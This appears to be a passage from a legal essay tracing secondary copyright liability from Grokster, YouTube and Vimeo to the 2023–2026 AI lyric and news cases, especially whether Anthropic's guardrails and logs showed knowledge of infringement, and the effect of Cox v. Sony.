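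The Supreme Court unanimously set the judgment aside in 2005. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces Justice Souter's opinion. Souter held that a company is liable for inducement, or intentionally encouraging infringement, if it distributes a product to promote infringing use and shows that aim through clear expression or other affirmative steps. Knowing that customers infringe is not enough, and neither are ordinary activities such as technical support and product updates. Souter did not hold that the companies should have built a central index.

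There was plenty of evidence of that object. StreamCast had prepared an advertisement that called its software the "#1 alternative to Napster", and its chief technology officer said the goal was to get sued because that was the best way to get into the news. Grokster sent users a newsletter promoting its ability to supply popular copyrighted material. Both companies helped users who asked how to play copyrighted films they had downloaded.

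The Ninth Circuit had thought it irrelevant that the companies had not tried to develop filters, because they had no duty to monitor. Souter disagreed, and said that the failure "underscores" their intentional facilitation of infringement. But he added in footnote 12 that, without other evidence of intent, a court cannot find contributory infringement merely because a company failed to take steps against it, if the product is capable of substantial noninfringing uses. A missing filter can therefore support a case of inducement but cannot prove it alone. The other evidence in *Grokster* was so strong that the lack of filters may not have affected the result.

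Besides failing to filter, StreamCast refused another company's offer to help monitor infringement and blocked the internet addresses of organisations it believed were monitoring its network. For business reasons, its executives did track how many songs by certain commercial artists were available, and an internal message indicated that they wanted more copyrighted songs on their networks than their rivals had. Souter treated this as a sign that they wanted to attract infringers. The company's own measurements therefore became evidence against it, even though it had never tried to identify infringing users.

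In a concurring opinion, Justice Breyer described how hard it would be for a judge to evaluate a company's failure to filter. The studios and several companies that sold filtering technology said filtering would be fairly easy. Grokster and a group of apparently disinterested computer science professors said it would not. Breyer thought that under *Sony*, judges would not necessarily have to decide who was right.

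Souter did not reach the vicarious claim, since inducement was enough to send the case back. The Supreme Court therefore vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment without rejecting its reasoning that a distributor with no means of supervising users was not vicariously liable.

### Simple measures and practical ability

Google had less control over its users than Napster but was less removed from them than Grokster. Perfect 10, which sold images to subscribers, complained that Google's image search led people to copies of its pictures on other websites. Those sites stored the infringing full-size images, and Google's results linked to them. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the Ninth Circuit applied a different test for each kind of secondary liability.

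On the contributory claim, the judges asked whether Google had actual knowledge that specific infringing images were available through its system, could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, and failed to take them. They reconciled this test with *Grokster* by inferring intent from a knowing failure to act. The Supreme Court revisited that inference in *Cox v. Sony* in 2026. The judges said Google was not liable solely because it had failed to develop technology that would avoid infringing images automatically. The parties disputed the factual question of whether Google had any simple measures available, and the judges sent that question back to the trial judge.

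The vicarious claim required Google to have both a legal right to stop the infringement and the practical ability to do so. Google's advertising contracts allowed it to end its partnership with a website that infringed copyright, but the site could still display the pictures after Google did so. Napster, by contrast, could remove users from the system on which they were infringing. The judges also accepted the trial judge's finding that Google's software could not compare every image on the internet with every copyrighted one. They concluded that, without image-recognition technology, Google had no practical ability to police the sites.

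Google could still have stopped indexing or linking to infringing sites. The judges said this was an argument about contributory liability, because it concerned Google's own conduct. Vicarious liability concerns a defendant's failure to make someone else stop. A service with too little control over an infringer to be vicariously liable may therefore still have to remove its own links to avoid contributory liability.

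The reasoning on practical ability in *Perfect 10* is in tension with the second *Napster* appeal. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that kept Napster offline until it could make a new audio filter work, but in *Perfect 10* it took Google's lack of image recognition as a given. The cases can be reconciled because Napster controlled its users' access and was already under an injunction. Still, *Perfect 10* left a company that had not developed a detection tool in a better legal position than *Napster* had seemed to.

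Practical ability was again the issue in *Rearden v. Disney*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2025. Disney had hired a visual-effects contractor for its film *Beauty and the Beast*, and the contractor used facial-capture software whose copyright Rearden owned. A jury found that Disney had the practical ability to supervise the contractor. The trial judge overturned that finding, but the Ninth Circuit restored it. Disney had a much closer relationship with the infringer than Google had, because a studio can ask its own contractor what software it is using. The case also makes the outcome of such disputes harder to predict, because if practical ability is a question for the jury, a company that is confident it could not have supervised someone may still have to persuade a jury of that.

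### What YouTube's staff wrote down

YouTube stored its users' videos, so it could not claim it had no way to see them. Viacom and other copyright owners sued it over about 79,000 clips. YouTube's main defense was the DMCA safe harbor for services that store users' material. The trial judge ruled for YouTube in 2010 because it had insufficient notice of the particular infringements. In the Second Circuit's *Viacom Int'l, Inc., Football Ass'n Premier League Ltd. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012), Judge Cabranes agreed that knowledge disqualifies a service from the safe harbor only if it is knowledge of specific infringements, but thought YouTube might have had such knowledge.

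YouTube employees had surveyed the site and estimated that 75 to 80 percent of all streams contained copyrighted material. Cabranes held that such estimates were not enough by themselves to show the required knowledge, because a service can promptly remove only material that it can identify. Actual knowledge and red-flag knowledge must both concern specific infringements. A service has actual knowledge if it really believed that specific material was infringing, and red-flag knowledge if it was aware of facts that would have made a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person.

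The company's internal messages were more damaging than its surveys. In March 2006 Jawed Karim, one of the founders, wrote a report listing well-known television shows whose episodes and clips "can still be found" on YouTube. He noted that the law did not require YouTube to monitor content, but thought the company would benefit from removing what was "blatantly illegal". Cabranes reasoned that a jury could conclude that Karim had located particular clips, believed they infringed, and left them up while the company studied the matter. In another exchange, a founder wanted to reject a CNN clip of the space shuttle, but his colleague Steve Chen replied that they could keep it until CNN's lawyers sent a letter.

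Chen was arguing for keeping a clip he knew might be a problem, whereas Karim was proposing a clean-up, but the two exchanges are much the same as evidence of knowledge because each shows that someone at YouTube was thinking about particular material. A company that reviews its own service to improve it can produce a list of items it has not yet removed, though the safe harbor protects it if it removes them quickly. Cabranes sent the case back partly because nobody had established whether the clips in the messages were among those in the lawsuit.

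### Willful blindness when there is no duty to look

The plaintiffs also accused YouTube of willful blindness, meaning that it deliberately avoided confirming what it suspected. Section 512(m) complicated this claim because it lets a service keep the safe harbor without looking for infringement. It seems strange, then, to penalise a service for not knowing what it would have found by looking.

Cabranes concluded that section 512(m) limits the doctrine of willful blindness but does not abolish it. A general awareness that infringement may be occurring creates no duty to search for it, but willful blindness can still establish knowledge of "specific instances of infringement". This is narrower than Posner's approach in *Aimster*, where it was enough that Deep must have strongly suspected his users were infringing.

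It is unclear what conduct would satisfy this narrower version of the doctrine. Someone can avoid confirming that a particular video infringes only if they already have a reason to suspect it. An employee who deliberately doesn't open a link to a probable infringement might qualify. A company that never looks at any videos probably would not, because it would have no reason to suspect a particular one.

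After the case returned to the trial judge, he found in 2013 that the plaintiffs had proved neither knowledge of specific infringements nor willful blindness to them, according to Midpage's case summary, *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube*. The parties settled in 2014 (Mass Law Blog, *Second Circuit Revisits DMCA “Red Flag” Safe Harbor, Building on YouTube Legacy*, 2025).

### Moderation inside the safe harbor

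A service can also lose the safe harbor if it has the "right and ability to control" infringing activity and receives a financial benefit directly attributable to it. This wording is close to the test for vicarious liability, and the plaintiffs in *Viacom* argued that Congress had meant the same thing. Under *Napster*, the power to block users for any reason is evidence of control. Cabranes saw that this reading would defeat the purpose of the safe harbor. A service has to remove infringing material to keep its protection, but every removal would prove that it had the control that forfeits the protection.

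He concluded that control in this part of the DMCA requires "something more" than the ability to remove or block material. He gave two examples, inducement as in *Grokster* and the conduct in *Perfect 10 v. Cybernet Ventures* (2002). Cybernet gave the websites in its programme detailed instructions on layout, appearance and content, and refused access to those that did not comply. In both examples, the company exerted "substantial influence" on what users did. The trial judge later found that YouTube had not exerted such influence.

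The safe harbor bars claims for money on every theory, including vicarious liability, so a service that qualifies does not owe damages for failing to police to the fullest extent. YouTube had let only designated partners use its tools for identifying copyrighted content, and some of the plaintiffs said that it had set up the tools deliberately to avoid finding infringements of their works. The Second Circuit held that YouTube did not lose its safe harbor by restricting the tools. Section 512(m) makes an exception only for standard technical measures, and the plaintiffs had not argued that the tools were such measures, so YouTube was free to monitor for some owners without monitoring for all.

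The Second Circuit's *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* (2025) tested how much human moderation a service could do before exceeding these limits. Vimeo, a video-sharing site, did not screen videos before users posted them, but it used software to find probable violations of its terms. One tool searched for the titles of current films, and another looked for videos about as long as a television episode. Staff reviewed what the tools found, along with videos that users had flagged. They also commented on videos, promoted some and demoted others. The record companies sued over 281 videos with copyrighted music, all of which Vimeo employees had interacted with.

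Judge Leval held that these interactions did not amount to red-flag knowledge. The court had ruled in 2016, in an earlier appeal in the same case, *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC*, that an employee does not have such knowledge merely from viewing a video that plays all of a recognizable song. Leval explained that it had to be obvious to the employee that the music was copyrighted, that the user had no licence, and that the use was not fair use, an exception that permits some unlicensed copying. Vimeo did not contest the first point. But users could buy music licences from Vimeo's own store, and some said that they had permission from EMI, the plaintiffs' group. Leval also pointed out that dozens of copyright scholars had recently disagreed about whether a single Andy Warhol portrait was fair use.

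The record companies argued that Vimeo's own warnings showed its staff could recognize infringement. Its lawyers had told employees not to put copyrighted music in their videos, and its standard reply to users was that adding such music "generally (but not always)" infringes copyright. Leval did not accept that this advice had taught the staff to tell infringement from fair use. The ruling is reassuring for companies that issue sensible warnings, but less so for those that hire specialists, because a plaintiff can also show red-flag knowledge by proving that a particular employee had expertise and knew facts that made the infringement obvious to an expert. A trained copyright reviewer who sees a video therefore creates more legal risk for the company than a general moderator who sees the same video.

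On control, Leval compared Vimeo with the service in *Mavrix v. LiveJournal*, a 2017 Ninth Circuit case. LiveJournal's moderators had reviewed every submission before publication and rejected nearly two-thirds, and the Ninth Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether this was control. Vimeo's staff promoted or demoted videos but did not stop people from posting. In 2012 Vimeo had 74 employees and users uploaded about 43,000 videos a day, so the staff could have affected only a tiny share. Vimeo did ban pornography, videos of people playing video games and videos that users had not helped create, but Leval thought Congress was unlikely to have denied protection to a service for excluding illegal content or catering to a particular audience.

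Leval's explanation of the rule is less favorable to a service that monitors heavily. He reasoned that Congress wanted to spare services the expense of checking everything. But if a company already spends a lot on monitoring and controlling posts for its own business purposes, checking them for copyright infringement adds only a modest cost. On this reasoning, a service that thoroughly reviews every post can lose protection it would have kept by moderating lightly. Leval noted an argument that control unrelated to infringement should not count at all, but did not decide it. The record companies had also waived what he considered a potentially forceful argument, that Vimeo encouraged infringement by promoting "lip-dubs", in which users mimed to popular songs.

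### What a designer could learn from the cases

By the end of 2025, a service that stored users' files had little reason to avoid ordinary moderation. Moderation did not forfeit the DMCA safe harbor, and the main drawback of checking more files was that the service had to act on whatever it found. Keeping an internal list of infringing material while leaving that material online was riskier. Reviewing every post before publication was a harder choice, because it might count as substantial influence. A service outside the safe harbor still faced the policing rule, so it had more reason to worry about the controls themselves.

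Leaving the controls out could reduce the risk of vicarious liability, but courts could still examine a company's motives, so records of the design decision could matter as much as the design. Souter acknowledged that networks like Grokster's had advantages, including lower server costs and often faster transfers. If an engineer had chosen the same design for those reasons, and the company had not advertised to infringers, footnote 12 would have protected the company from liability based only on the missing filter.

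Aimster's approach was the worst of the available options, because Deep was involved enough to be responsible for the service and had no good explanation for being unable to see what it did.

None of these cases involved a company that switched off a working monitoring system because of what it found. Under Posner's cost test, such a company would have to explain why continuing to monitor was too expensive. Under *Viacom*, it might keep its safe harbor unless it had avoided confirming particular infringements. A plaintiff could also cite the shutdown as evidence of intent, and that argument would be stronger than the studios' argument about filters that Grokster never built.

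## Guardrails as evidence of knowledge in the first AI cases, 2023 to 2025

A chatbot has no index of files like Napster's or library of uploads like YouTube's, so it was unclear what its provider would have to know before a court could hold the provider responsible for a user's infringement. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of how copyright law applies to the companies that build and run generative models, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argued that a provider has only general knowledge of infringement until it receives a notice, after which it must prevent similar outputs.

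Preventing similar outputs is harder than what Napster first had to do. Napster could delete a file name from its index, but a model generates each answer anew, so a provider that receives a notice about one song's lyrics has nothing to delete. It could retrain the model without the song, at great expense, or add a guardrail that detects when a user requests the lyrics or the model produces them. Most providers would presumably choose the guardrail, which could then log each time it was triggered. Judge Patel had faced a similar problem in 2001, when she ordered Napster to search for listed songs and ruled that the results would count as knowledge.

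The music publishers who sued Anthropic in 2023 eventually argued that its guardrails had given it knowledge of infringement, even though no court had ordered it to look for any.

### The cost of having control

Anderson focuses more on control than on knowledge. He applies *Napster*'s policing rule to OpenAI's terms of use, which let the company suspend an account if the user breaks its policies or could cause risk or harm to OpenAI or anyone else, a bar he calls seemingly low. Because the terms reserve a right to block users, he thinks OpenAI could be vicariously liable if it does not use that right as fully as its system allows. He also thinks moderation tools, bans and restrictions on the programming interface make a developer more vulnerable to such a claim. He doubts that offering a free version would help a developer avoid liability, since it works as marketing for the paid one.

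Developers of open models face less legal risk, especially universities that offer them for free. Anderson concludes that the law may "reward a lack of oversight" and discourage developers from governing their models responsibly.

He is right about the difference between hosted and open models. But a provider that hosts its model would gain little by removing its moderation tools. It could still refuse requests and close accounts, and in the *Green* department-store case an unused contractual power was enough to establish control. It would also lose its best answer to a vicarious liability claim, that it used its power to stop the infringement. The legal disadvantage comes mostly from hosting the model, and commercial developers have strong reasons to host, such as charging for each request.

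The earliest AI complaints did not raise these questions very clearly. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the plaintiffs argued that every output of Meta's LLaMA models was an infringing derivative work, and that Meta was vicariously liable because it controlled and profited from the outputs. A group of artists made a similar claim about every image from the image generator Stable Diffusion. If judges had accepted this theory, what a particular user asked for would hardly have mattered. But the judge in *Kadrey* rejected it and dismissed everything except the direct infringement claim, and the artists' version also met with scepticism, according to Anderson.

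To hold a developer liable for its users' infringement, plaintiffs then needed evidence that users had obtained copies of particular works. The developer's logs were an obvious place to look for it.

### Publicised infringement in the New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached more than 100 pages of examples of allegedly infringing outputs. OpenAI accused the newspaper of paying someone to exploit a bug with deceptive prompts that broke the company's terms of use. The Times replied that it had simply prompted the chatbot with the opening words or sentences of its articles (IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive*).

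In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the newspaper's contributory infringement claim go ahead. He found it plausible that users had infringed, based on the examples and on allegations that such infringement was "widely publicized". OpenAI and Microsoft argued that they could be liable only if they actually knew of specific infringements, not merely that infringement was possible. Stein found the allegations sufficient to infer actual or constructive knowledge. He also held that *Sony*, the video recorder case, did not bar the claim, and stressed that the companies had an ongoing relationship with their users at the time of the infringement.

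Together, the publicity and the relationship gave OpenAI a reason to investigate. Unlike the seller of a video recorder, OpenAI could find out what users were obtaining and try to stop it.

Stein's reasoning did not depend on what OpenAI's monitoring had found. A provider that kept no records could have read the same news reports and, under his approach, would have had the same reason to investigate. In 2025, his ruling gave developers little reason to think ignorance would protect them in New York, although the Times's contributory claim later ended after *Cox v. Sony*.

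### How the guardrails first helped Anthropic

A group of music publishers led by Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023. They alleged that the company had copied the lyrics of about 500 songs to train its Claude models, and that Claude gave the lyrics to users who asked for them. They requested a preliminary injunction covering both the training and the outputs.

Anthropic and the publishers settled the part of the injunction dispute that concerned outputs. Anthropic agreed to maintain the guardrails already on its current models and products, and the court approved the agreement in January 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*. The publishers still sought an order against training on their lyrics, which Judge Eumi K. Lee, a federal trial judge in California, denied in March 2025.

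The guardrails helped Anthropic at this stage. To get an injunction, the publishers had to show irreparable harm, and they argued partly that Anthropic was damaging their reputations. But most of their evidence for this came from Claude's outputs, and Judge Lee found that the guardrails agreement had already dealt with those (Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*). She also thought the proposed order was too broad. It could have covered hundreds of thousands of works, including ones the publishers had not yet acquired, and Anthropic had no clear way to tell which works it covered.

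The agreement also made it harder for Anthropic to drop its guardrails if they became a legal liability.

A day after denying the injunction, Judge Lee dismissed the contributory and vicarious claims. The complaint alleged that unidentified users "might" ask Claude for the publishers' lyrics, and she held that this was not enough to show infringement by a third party. At a hearing, the publishers seemed to acknowledge that they or their investigators had written at least some of the prompts in their examples. She did not decide whether an investigator's prompt could count as a user's infringement.

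The contributory claim also lacked specific allegations that Anthropic knew of any infringement by users, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025) explains. The vicarious claim failed only because the publishers had not shown that any user infringed. Judge Lee gave them 30 days to try again.

### The amended complaint

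The publishers filed a new complaint on April 25, 2025, with far more detail about what users were doing. They said that in the nine days before they sued, the word "lyric" had appeared in more than 170,000 records of Claude prompts and outputs. They alleged that many of these were requests for the publishers' songs or answers that copied them. They also alleged that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, had asked for the lyrics to Bob Dylan's "Desolation Row", and that users discussed ways around the guardrails on a Reddit forum that Anthropic employees visited.

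Anthropic answered that the allegations were still too general. It said the publishers had not alleged that any employee saw the Reddit post they cited, or that Brown received an infringing answer (Complete Music Update's *Guardrails aren't proof of infringement says Anthropic* (2025)).

The count of 170,000 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a search for "lyric" would also find people asking Claude to write a new song, explain a line or translate a verse they had pasted in. But the publishers needed only some of the requests to come from real users who received protected lyrics, and with so many requests it would be surprising if none had. The count also shows that guardrails were not the only source of evidence, since a company's stored conversations can be searched in a lawsuit even if the company never analysed them.

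The publishers' most important new argument was that Anthropic's guardrails showed what it knew.

### The order of October 6, 2025

Anthropic moved to dismiss the secondary claims again. Judge Lee refused in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025). The publishers had offered five arguments that Anthropic knew or had reason to know of specific infringements, and she needed only the one about guardrails. It relied on four allegations:

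1. Anthropic built its first guardrails, before the lawsuit, because it had detected specific instances of Claude reproducing the publishers' lyrics.
2. While developing and improving the guardrails, it collected users' prompts and Claude's outputs, including outputs that copied lyrics.
3. Each time a user's request for the lyrics triggered a guardrail, Anthropic received a notice and so became aware of that prompt.
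4. In studying how people used Claude, it examined users' efforts to evade the guardrails and identified cases where the guardrails failed and Claude produced infringing lyrics.

Judge Lee applied the *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* test, which requires actual knowledge that specific infringing material is available and a failure to take simple measures against it. She concluded that the four allegations satisfied the knowledge requirement. The publishers had also argued that "reason to know" was enough. She noted that Ninth Circuit law on this was unsettled, but did not have to resolve it because the publishers had met the stricter standard.

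Judge Lee assumed that the four allegations were true, as judges do on a motion to dismiss, but had not found that any of them was. Anthropic said they were "not true", and she replied that it could present its version of the facts later.

Complete Music Update nevertheless reported that Judge Lee had ruled that Anthropic's safety features "prove" that it knew. One sentence in the order can be read that way, because it states that Anthropic "had actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement". But that sentence begins "Based on these allegations", and in the next paragraph she describes the allegations only as a plausible basis for inferring knowledge.

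Anthropic disputed only the knowledge element of the contributory claim, so Judge Lee did not consider whether the guardrails were themselves the "simple measures" that the *Amazon* test requires. That would have been Anthropic's natural defense if the case had gone further, because a company that detects its model reproducing a song and then blocks the song has acted on its knowledge. The publishers had described the early guardrails as "limited," so they would probably have replied that the guardrails were not enough.

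Anthropic contested the vicarious claim only by denying that it had a direct financial interest in the infringement. Judge Lee rejected this argument, as she had in March. The publishers alleged that Anthropic was paid each time a user requested their lyrics, and again each time its API generated output copying them. Judge Lee also found it plausible that the lyrics helped draw customers to Claude. A company that bills for each request has a much more direct financial connection to what users do than Napster had.

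*Concord* supports the worry that guardrails can be used to prove knowledge. It is not authority for Anderson's separate point that moderation tools can be used to prove control, meaning the ability to supervise users, because Anthropic did not dispute control.

### What a guardrail can prove

The existence of a guardrail shows only that a company foresaw a risk. The publishers' own complaint suggests an innocent explanation for Anthropic's guardrails. It cites a 2020 research paper on language models as evidence that some of the company's founders knew such models memorise a lot of their training data and "regurgitate" it. People who knew that could have decided to block song lyrics before any user asked for them. The allegation that Anthropic acted because it had detected specific instances is important because, without it, the guardrails are consistent with Anthropic having no specific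 knowledge.

A blocked request proves a little more, because it shows that a user tried to get the lyrics. But if the guardrail worked, the user received nothing and probably infringed nothing. An output filter complicates this slightly, since Claude may have generated the words before the filter removed them. Even so, contributory liability depends on someone else's infringement, and a log of successful blocks mostly records attempts that did not lead to any. The log could still matter if the same person tried repeatedly and later succeeded, because the company would then have had a reason to watch the account.

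It is also unclear whether anyone at Anthropic would have seen the notice. The publishers alleged that Anthropic "became aware" of the prompts each time a guardrail was triggered. If the guardrail worked like the classifiers that AI companies describe in their public documents, the notice may have been only a database entry. Nobody could read every relevant conversation if the publishers were right that nearly 20,000 records a day mentioned lyrics. A court would have to decide whether a company knows what its software has recorded but no employee has read. Judge Lee did not decide this in the order, because she accepted the allegation of awareness as it stood.

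Collected prompts and outputs are harder to assess because their value as evidence depends largely on what the company did with them. Engineers need examples to build a filter that recognises copied lyrics, and somebody may have labelled those examples as copies. A label that named the song in an actual user's conversation would be good evidence of specific knowledge. But engineers can also write test prompts themselves, and an example produced by Anthropic's own staff would show only that Claude could reproduce a song, not that a user had obtained it. A large set of unsorted user conversations would be even weaker evidence of specific knowledge.

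A recorded failure is the strongest evidence of the four. If an employee studied a conversation in which a user got past the guardrail and received a particular song's lyrics, Anthropic would know what was copied and which account had asked for it. The employee's record would resemble the report in which a YouTube founder listed television shows that were still on the site. The most conscientious part of the work therefore produces the most damaging record, because a company has to study such failures to improve its guardrails.

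But Napster could remove an infringing file before the next person downloaded it, whereas a user who got lyrics from Claude already has them. Knowledge of that conversation therefore matters mainly for what the company does next. If Claude will still give the same lyrics to the next person who uses the same trick, the infringing material is arguably still "available" in the sense of the *Amazon* test. A developer has a good answer to this argument if it fixes the weakness within days, but not if it records the same failure for months without fixing it, particularly if its engineers had written down how to do so.

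The records can also help a provider. Anthropic has argued that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in the case, and account records are probably the easiest way to show who wrote a prompt. A provider's records could also show that a guardrail stopped nearly all requests for a song, although a precise success rate would reveal the failures too, as it did for Napster.

### The objection that prevention should not create knowledge

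Anthropic objected that the publishers were trying to show that guardrails "designed specifically to prevent infringement" had given it actual knowledge of infringement. The objection has some force as a matter of policy. If building a filter exposes a company to a claim it would otherwise have defeated, its lawyers may advise it not to build one, or to build one that keeps no records. A court created a similar problem for online services that moderated their message boards when it held Prodigy liable as a publisher, and Congress intervened.

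The publishers answered that Anthropic was rehashing its earlier arguments and ignoring their new evidence. Their complaint contains a better reply, because it relies less on the purpose of the guardrails than on what Anthropic allegedly learned from building and running them. A shopkeeper who installs a camera to deter theft still knows about a theft he sees on it. The purpose of a guardrail is relevant to whether a company wanted people to infringe, but the *Amazon* test, as Judge Lee applied it, depended on knowledge and the failure to take simple measures.

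Under the law as it stood in 2025, the publishers had the stronger argument, at least about failures that employees had studied. Anthropic's objection is much stronger when knowledge is inferred from the mere presence of a filter or from the requests it blocked. Judge Lee considered the four allegations together, so her order gives little guidance on which of them would have been enough alone. A company trying to reduce its legal risk could not tell from the order whether to stop logging blocked requests or to stop studying failures.

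The order also does not show that Anthropic would have been safe without guardrails. The publishers had four other arguments about knowledge, which Judge Lee did not decide. Without guardrails, Claude would presumably have reproduced more lyrics, and Anthropic would have had no guardrails to offer in January 2025, when the publishers wanted an injunction against its outputs.

### Knowledge without monitoring in the Cohere case

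A ruling in New York showed how publishers could allege knowledge without evidence from a developer's guardrails. News and magazine publishers sued Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. One of Cohere's features answers questions using outside sources it finds, and the publishers said it returned their articles in full, in long excerpts or in close paraphrase. They attached 75 examples, 50 of which they said contained verbatim copying.

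Cohere argued that the publishers had to allege that it actually knew of specific acts of infringement. The judge called this a "heightened knowledge standard" from the Ninth Circuit and noted that the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, had not adopted it. Under the standard the judge applied, a defendant had to know or have reason to know of the infringement, and a general awareness that infringement was possible was not enough (Loeb & Loeb, *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*, November 2025 summary).

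To show knowledge, the publishers alleged that Cohere had programmed its system to fetch their articles and give them to users. They also alleged that it had ignored the copyright notices on their websites, their instructions to its automated software not to copy the sites, and their cease-and-desist letters. The judge denied Cohere's motion to dismiss, as Stein had mostly denied OpenAI's.

How much a developer gained legally by not monitoring therefore depended partly on where it was sued. In California, Judge Lee had relied on guardrail records to find specific knowledge, so a developer could hope that having fewer records would help. In New York, plaintiffs could rely on publicity, letters and the design of the product, and a developer cannot avoid any of these by not looking at its logs. Large AI companies have customers in both places and cannot be sure where a copyright owner will sue,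 so even in 2025, giving up monitoring to benefit from the California rule would have been risky.

Both courts were still ruling on complaints. Neither had decided what the companies knew or heard evidence from the people who ran their systems.

### What became of the claims against Anthropic

In March 2026 the publishers changed their approach and asked Judge Lee for partial summary judgment, a ruling without trial on points where the important facts are undisputed. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) concerns only direct infringement and Anthropic's fair use defense. The publishers argue that Anthropic itself copied the lyrics of all 499 songs now in the case, in training Claude and in its outputs. On this theory they do not have to prove what Anthropic knew about its users, because direct infringement does not require knowledge.

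It also avoids the problem of who wrote the prompts. The publishers say that Claude gave their investigators exact or nearly exact lyrics for all 499 songs, and that supplying a copy to a copyright owner's investigator is itself infringement. They argue that Anthropic acted deliberately because it selected the training material and designed the system that delivers the lyrics. They add that holding users responsible would punish people for copies they never requested.

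In 2025 the publishers stressed that Anthropic had guardrails before the lawsuit, since that suggested it already knew of infringement. They now say that Anthropic added them only after the suit, and a heading in their 2026 motion refers to Anthropic's "after-the-fact adoption" of copyright guardrails (PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026)). The two accounts are difficult to reconcile unless the early guardrails were so limited that the publishers no longer count them. Anthropic maintains that it has long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them.

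To counter the fair use defense, the publishers also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who testified that models should not output copyrighted content because doing so is "against the law". Avoiding illegal output is a sensible reason to have a guardrail, but a company's opponents can quote that reason whenever the guardrail fails.

On April 19, 2026, after *Cox v. Sony*, the publishers told Anthropic that they would no longer pursue the contributory and vicarious claims, and asked it to agree to a dismissal with prejudice, which would prevent them from bringing the claims again. Anthropic declined. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026), filed the next day, said that if Anthropic kept refusing, the publishers would ask Judge Lee for permission to remove the claims from their complaint. The publishers gave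 no reason for dropping them.

Anthropic asked for judgment on those claims anyway, in its own motion dated April 20. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarises Anthropic's other arguments, including that training on lyrics is fair use and that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer if the output contains lyrics.

That last argument would have been dangerous for Anthropic a year earlier, because a secondary claim requires direct infringement by a user. It is much less risky now that the publishers have abandoned their secondary claims. If Judge Lee agrees that users are the direct infringers, the publishers will have no secondary claim in this suit to hold Anthropic responsible for what users obtained. Without those claims, a jury in the case is also unlikely to decide whether a triggered guardrail gave anyone at Anthropic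 knowledge of an infringement.

Judge Lee heard the summary judgment motions on October 21, 2026. She seemed open to the fair use defense for training and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But at another hearing on October 30, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). No ruling on the motions had emerged by early December.

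The publishers have a second suit against Anthropic and Amodei, over more than 20,000 songs. On November 4, a judge dismissed claims in that suit but allowed the publishers to amend them (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). The dismissal probably did not cover every claim, because in August Anthropic had challenged only those about outputs and the removal of copyright information, and Amodei had challenged a claim that he was directly liable for downloading pirated copies through file-sharing software (PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting*, 2026).

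## Cox v. Sony in 2026 and its effect on AI copyright cases

In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), dated March 25, seven U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a service does not commit contributory infringement merely because it knows that some of its users infringe. The case concerned an internet provider, not an AI developer. The provider had received a great many complaints about its customers and had let nearly all of those customers stay online. The ruling changed the law that the music publishers' secondary claims against Anthropic depended on, and the publishers gave up those claims less than four weeks later.

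### An internet provider and its 13-notice policy

Cox Communications sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects people sharing songs illegally and traces them to an internet address. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices of this sharing. Cox could match each address to a subscriber's account, but it could not tell who in a household, coffee shop or dormitory had used the connection.

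Cox said it responded to infringement notices in escalating steps. After the second notice it sent the subscriber a warning. After more notices it cut off access until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber phoned and listened to a warning. After 13 notices it could terminate the account. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement MarkMonitor identified. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement but cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also cited employees who were frustrated with the notices and did not want to lose revenue by acting on them.

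A jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement of 10,017 works, decided that the infringement was willful, and awarded $1 billion. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit threw out the vicarious verdict because Cox charged a flat monthly fee and did not profit directly from infringement. But it upheld the contributory verdict, reasoning that supplying a product to someone you know will use it to infringe is culpable enough to create liability. The Supreme Court agreed to review only the contributory claim.

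### Two ways to prove intent

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or that the service is tailored to it. A provider induces infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, as Grokster did when it marketed its software as a tool for infringing. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had not encouraged anyone to infringe, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes, so Cox won.

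Thomas presented the rule as settled law. He relied on *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911), in which the Court held a film company liable for advertising its unauthorised film of *Ben-Hur* to theatres. The Court remarked there that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's unlawful plans would not be enough. Thomas also relied on the video recorder case, where the Court found no precedent for liability based on constructive knowledge, and on footnote 12 of *Grokster*, about companies that merely fail to prevent infringement. He added that Congress had written the same two forms of liability into patent law, and cited *Central Bank of Denver* (1994) to show that Congress ordinarily creates secondary liability expressly.

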